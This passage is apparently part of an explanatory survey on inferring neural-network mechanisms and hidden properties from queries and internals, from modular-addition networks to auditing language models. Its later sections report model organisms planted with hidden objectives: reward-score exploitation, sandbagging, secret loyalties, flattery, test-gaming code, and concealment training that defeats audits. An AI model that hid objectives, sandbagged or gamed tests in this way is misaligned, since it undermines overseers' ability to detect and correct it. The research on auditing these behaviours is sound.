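|---|---|---|---|
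| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so all the pizza logits are tied at zero. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can fall to 0.027. Trained networks deal with this by using several circles that order the numbers differently, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be so on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

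The clock network that Zhong and colleagues examined also had perfect accuracy, so it gives the same labels as the pizza network, but its scores are different. They took the correct answer's logit for every pair of numbers and measured how much it varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be close to 0 for a pizza network, because its logit depends on the difference. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Full probabilities would show the same pattern.

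Measurements using the networks' internals supported this classification. Zhong and colleagues calculated how the logits responded to small changes in each of the two numbers' internal positions. The pizza algorithm treats the two numbers alike. The responses to the two numbers had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

The score test works well for deciding between two known algorithms, but networks can learn others. Only 34% of the single-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to count as either type. An investigator who knew only about the clock and pizza algorithms could misclassify the rest. Zhong and colleagues also define a pizza network by its output pattern rather than its exact circuit, so a low ratio is evidence for a family of circuits but doesn't identify which one the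 network uses.

Whether two mechanisms count as different can also depend on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly even intervals, such as every fourth number, and groups with different intervals together identify the answer. The networks may be the same at this level and still differ in how they combine the two inputs. Networks A and C are a similar case, since both add up the positive inputs.

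### Texture and shape

A dispute about image classifiers shows how hard it can be to infer which features a network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks and people on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture.

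A standard ResNet-50 classified that picture as an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability. The next-highest probabilities were 26.4% for an indri, a kind of lemur, and 9.6% for a black swan. It gave a picture of elephant skin alone an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant. Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks strongly favoured texture overall, while people favoured shape. When they trained the same architecture on repainted photographs, it learned to favour shape, so the architecture alone didn't determine the preference for texture.

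These results show which cue wins when the two conflict. They don't show how much the network depends on either cue in ordinary pictures. Consider an invented classifier that decides between cats and elephants, where each cue is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant:

score = shape + 1.5 × texture

The classifier answers "cat" when the score is positive. A cat's shape adds 1 and an elephant's skin subtracts 1.5, so a picture with both scores −0.5. The classifier therefore follows the texture whenever shape and texture conflict. But if we remove the texture by setting it to 0, the classifier still gets every picture right from the shape alone. Counting only its answers to conflicting pictures would wrongly suggest that it relies completely on texture.

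The test pictures could also cause the preference. If the classifier weighted both cues equally but the texture in the pictures was 1.5 times as strong, the answers would be the same. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found evidence that the original pictures contained much more texture than shape. When the researchers replaced the textured background with white and gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. Enlarging the object had a similar effect, because its textured area grows faster than its outline.

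Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour separately instead of setting the cues against each other. They conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of small parts of an object. More modern training methods and architectures substantially reduced the reliance on local shape. Models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, while models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

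This weakens the inference from the answers that Geirhos and colleagues recorded to the claim that the network has learned a "texture-based representation". It doesn't overturn the answers themselves, since a network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still lose more accuracy when local shape is missing.

Suppressing cues is a better test of dependence, but smoothing away texture can also blur the small edges that make up local shape, and the altered pictures may be unlike anything in the training data. The disagreement may also be partly about words, because the outline of a single scale could count as local shape while a patch of scales counts as texture. Neither experiment shows what the units inside the network compute.

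### What queries can settle about a mechanism

Queries can refute a claim about a mechanism if the claim implies an output the network doesn't give. For example, the kinks in network A's score rule out a plain weighted sum of its inputs. Similarly, a classifier that still recognises objects with all their texture removed doesn't need texture to recognise them.

Queries can also make one mechanism more probable than another if the two produce different outputs. Suppose clock and pizza networks are equally common, and 90% of pizza networks and 10% of clock networks have a low ratio in the score test. A network with a low ratio then has a 90% chance of being a pizza network. But if a third, equally common type has a low ratio as often as pizza networks do, the chance is only 47%. The calculation therefore depends on having a complete list of candidates, and the queries won't reveal that one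 is missing.

If two mechanisms produce the same output for every input, no number of queries can change their relative probabilities. An investigator might still prefer network A to network C because it has fewer units, or because training is more likely to produce it. These may be good reasons, but they come from general knowledge about networks, not from the queries.

Other claims require a measurement inside the network. At (2, −1), raising x2 to −0.5 leaves the score at 1 in both network A and network C. Network A's units don't change either, but in network C, u rises from 1 to 1.5 and w falls from 1 to 0.5, so its units do respond to x2.

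The two networks also respond differently when units are switched off. At (2, 2), both have a score of 3. Switching off either of network A's units lowers the score to 1. In network C, switching off u also lowers the score to 1, since w then switches on and partly replaces it, but switching off v or w has no effect.

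## Tests on models whose hidden properties are known

An experimenter who trains a network knows facts about it that an outsider doesn't, such as its number of layers or its training data. If the outsider tries to infer one of these facts from queries alone, the experimenter can check the answer. Repeating this with many models shows how often such inferences are right, even when the outputs are compatible with several mechanisms.

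### Predicting how a network was built

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues ran this test on classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained 10,000 networks with different designs, training algorithms and training data, and discarded those less than 98% accurate. Combining some of the remaining networks into ensembles brought the total to 11,282 classifiers. Each had 12 known attributes, such as whether it used max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

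They then trained a second network, the metamodel, to predict these attributes from a classifier's answers:

- Send the same 100 digit pictures to 5,000 of the classifiers. Each returns ten probabilities per picture, or 1,000 numbers in total.
- Train the metamodel to predict all 12 attributes from those 1,000 numbers.
- Send the 100 pictures to 1,000 other classifiers and compare the metamodel's predictions with the truth.

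In another version, they also adjusted the pixels of the 100 pictures to make the attributes easier to predict. This requires the gradients of the 5,000 training classifiers, but only queries to the classifier under test. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, and of a metamodel that received only the top label for each ordinary picture:

| Attribute | Guessing | Top labels, ordinary pictures | Probabilities, ordinary pictures | Probabilities, optimised pictures |
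|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 50.0% | 58.8% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Size of convolution filters | 50.0% | 49.9% | 84.6% | 97.7% |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Part of the training data used | 14.3% | 30.7% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Activation function | 25.0% | 31.2% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 33.3% | 73.8% | 84.8% |
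| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Number of fully connected layers | 33.3% | 33.7% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Training algorithm | 33.3% | 36.1% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Single network or ensemble | 50.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% |
| Batch size (examples per training step) | 33.3% | 35.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Number of parameters | 12.5% | 19.6% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Average | 34.9% | 39.5% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

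Even the predictions behind these figures don't use all the information in the answers. Which part of the data was used determines how much was used, so inferring the amount from the predicted part would have been more accurate than predicting it separately.

Every network labels at least 98% of digits correctly, so the networks' top labels for ordinary pictures are nearly identical and therefore almost useless. Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single labels reveal a great deal, but their evidence is the metamodel's 54.4% average when each network returned its *least* likely digit, which an ordinary interface wouldn't provide.

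Label access works much better with a specially made picture. To detect max-pooling, researchers adjusted one picture until networks with max-pooling tended to label it "1" and networks without it tended to label it "0". The picture's label then identified max-pooling in unseen networks with 94.8% accuracy. Each attribute needs a different picture, and the average accuracy over all 12 attributes was 52.7%.

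The metamodel's accuracy fell when the tested networks differed from the training collection. Oh and colleagues measured how much of its advantage over guessing remained. For example, if guessing is right 35% of the time and the metamodel's usual accuracy is 80%, keeping 70% of the advantage means an accuracy of 66.5%. With optimised pictures, the metamodel kept 92.0% of its advantage when it was trained on networks with two or three convolutional layers and tested on networks with four. It kept 70.0% when the tested networks used a training algorithm and a batch size that were both absent from the training collection.

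These figures leave out the attributes that differed. A metamodel trained only on networks with two or three layers can't predict four, so it would always get the number of layers wrong. All the networks also had the same basic convolutional layout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a very different design.

A smaller test used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five design families. With 100 ordinary photographs, a metamodel identified the family of an unseen network with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. However, its training collection always included closely related networks, such as other ResNets when the tested network was a ResNet.

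### Turning a language model into a point

Language models return text instead of ten probabilities, so an investigator first has to convert their answers into numbers. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) do this with a sentence-embedding model, a separate network that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

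Every model in a collection answers the same m queries. The distance between two models is the square root of the average squared distance between their embedded answers. If their answers to three queries are 0, 0.3 and 0.6 apart, the distance between the models is √((0 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3), or about 0.39. Multidimensional scaling, a standard statistical method, then places each model as a point in a space of about eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match the distances between models as closely as possible. An ordinary classifier learns which parts of the space contain models with the property of interest, and predicts whether a new model has the property from its position.

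The first query in the example contributed nothing, because both models gave the same answer. To describe how informative a query q is, Helm and colleagues split the squared distance between the answers of models f and f′ into two factors:

squared distance = α(q) × φ(f, f′)

Here φ is how much the two models differ in some respect, and α is how strongly the query brings out that difference. If the models differ in several respects, the squared distance is a sum of such products. A query with an α of zero carries no information about the corresponding difference.

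If a share ρ of the possible queries is uninformative about a given difference, the probability that m random queries all miss it is ρᵐ. With r such differences, the probability of missing at least one is at most r × ρᵐ. For ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, nine queries bring this below 5%. They will probably include an informative query, but that doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

Helm and colleagues tested three properties. The first was whether the further training of a small Qwen model had included questions about politics. The second was whether a system prompt contained a sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. The third was whether a fictional company's chatbot had access to restricted documents. This is how often a random forest, one of four classifiers they compared, was right about unseen models when the queries concerned the relevant subject:

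| Hidden property | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in the training data | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Biased system prompt | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Access to restricted documents | 83% | 99% | 100% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The queries didn't have to mention the property directly. For example, the questions used to detect the biased system prompt asked for ordinary recommendations and avoided words such as "natural" and "traditional".

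An investigator may not know which queries are relevant, so Helm and colleagues also estimated α from the answers. They made a table of squared distances, with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models, and extracted its main pattern. They treated queries that contributed strongly to this pattern as informative. This method separated relevant queries from irrelevant ones with about 70% accuracy in each of the three tasks, and using the selected queries to classify models worked better than using a random mixture.

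The procedure doesn't use the models' labels to choose queries, so it favors queries that reveal the largest difference among the models. If the models differed most in answer length, it could select queries that reveal length and discard those that reveal the hidden property. The choice of embedding model also matters. With a different one, the selection was no better than chance for the biased system prompts.

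### The reference collection

Both methods need a collection of similar models whose hidden properties are already known. Oh and colleagues trained theirs, which took 40 days of graphics-processor time. Helm and colleagues used 100 or 120 variants per task, all made from the same underlying model. In their simulations, extra queries couldn't compensate for too few models with known properties.

Someone investigating a commercial model can build some of these collections but not others. They can easily write 100 system prompts for a model available through an interface, then test whether an unknown deployment of the same model has a similar instruction. Finding out whether the company trained the model on particular documents is much harder, because that would require versions trained with and without them.

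The reported accuracy also depends on the collection of models. Suppose all the models in a collection that were trained on politics also write long answers. A classifier could learn to recognise long answers, score well on other models from the collection, and misclassify a model that writes at length for another reason. Both groups randomly varied their models, which makes this less likely, but only for features they thought to vary.

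### Auditing models with planted behaviour

An investigator can look for unusual behaviour in one model at a time without a reference collection. To test whether this works, researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour and challenge others to discover it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. In a game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit faults in how its answers were scored.

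A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each copy of the model either on conversations that demonstrated one behaviour or on invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train it not to reveal the behaviour when asked. Combining each behaviour with both kinds of training data and both concealment methods produced 56 models.

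The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool:

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
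| Another model generates many openings for the model's reply | Control over the whole input text | 51.6% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | Control over the whole input text | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many texts for the model to continue | Control over the whole input text | 58.0% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

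The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they require more access than a typical chat window, which doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply. Access alone didn't help much when the agent had to write the inputs itself. It succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time with the same three tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

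Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, the same tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

An agent with internal access could still chat with the model, so it never had less information than the agent with no tool. Its lower scores must come from how it used the tool. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The comparison is good evidence about how well these tools work for this agent, but weaker evidence about the value of internal access itself. The query-based tools also generated varied inputs in response to the agent's hints, while three of the internal tools always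 used the same 50 general prompts.

Access to a model's internals clearly helped in one case. Chat alone revealed the model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, raised this to 8. Another internal tool reached 14, and two query-based tools reached 15. But Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing the tools, so these results may overstate how well all of them work. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Having the model write the user's messages revealed this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, but none of the internal tools helped to find it.

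Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that query-only methods did best. They trained models to use a secret (a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. When the questions asked about the secret directly, writing the start of the model's reply or having it write the user's message let the smaller model guess the instruction and the gender correctly more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations did better than the plain answers but worse than these two methods. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations when it refuses. None of the methods worked well for the secret word.

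The guessing model was told what kind of secret to look for, which made its task much easier. For gender, it only had to choose between two answers. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special method.

### False alarms

An investigator could score well in these tests by reporting a problem in every model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore included both harmless models and models with a planted fault, which was sandbagging, or scoring below one's true ability on a test. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which were sandbagging.

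In the first phase, the investigators could read test transcripts, write their own prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they could also train the models. With another 80 person-hours, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

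The activations correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, so they were more informative than the transcripts. They also produced false alarms, because the first team had given the models odd but harmless habits. The result shows that investigators can fail even with all this access, but five models and one team are too few to measure how often.

Access to the training data can help when querying the model doesn't. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in a model. Fixed sets of prompts never revealed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured, but screening the training data flagged suspicious examples.

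### Planted and natural behaviour

All these success rates are for deliberately planted behaviour, usually added with a short period of further training. Behaviour that arises in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that short, narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals, so planted behaviour may be easier to detect in those internals. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that wrote out a plan to underperform might be easier to catch, unless it also adapted to the investigators' methods.

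The way researchers plant a behaviour can determine which kind of access looks better. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made methods that use internals unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. For the later version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

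Training can also damage a model in ways that make an audit harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that answer "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. Their scores for ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason, so an investigator who relied on questions would learn little from it. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a different training method, and the new models stayed closer to the original.

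They also studied 19 models from another collection with the logit lens, a method that uses a model's intermediate activations to see which tokens it favours partway through the computation. The method worked better on models whose general knowledge was closer to the original's (a correlation of 0.76). With so few models, this correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the method to fail, but it is a good reason to check a planted model's general abilities before drawing conclusions from an audit.

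The difficulty also depends on how the property was planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which combination most resembles a fault that arises by itself. A good result on these models wouldn't rule out a cryptographic backdoor that no efficient set of queries can find.

### Finding a behaviour and identifying its cause

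An investigator can have the right evidence and still not recognise the behaviour. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the investigating agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for excessive agreement with the user.

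Recognising the behaviour doesn't identify its cause either. AuditBench contains four versions of each behaviour, made with different training, and an agent that reports "this model flatters users" is right about all four. The agent doesn't have to determine whether the model learned to flatter from conversations or documents, or which internal computation produces the flattery. The methods of Oh and colleagues and Helm and colleagues can identify a fact about a model's training if it is among the labelled possibilities, but they don't describe how that fact changes the model's behaviour.

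Detecting sandbagging requires finding out why a model answers wrongly, because a model that hides an ability and one that lacks it can give the same wrong answers. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the training also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.
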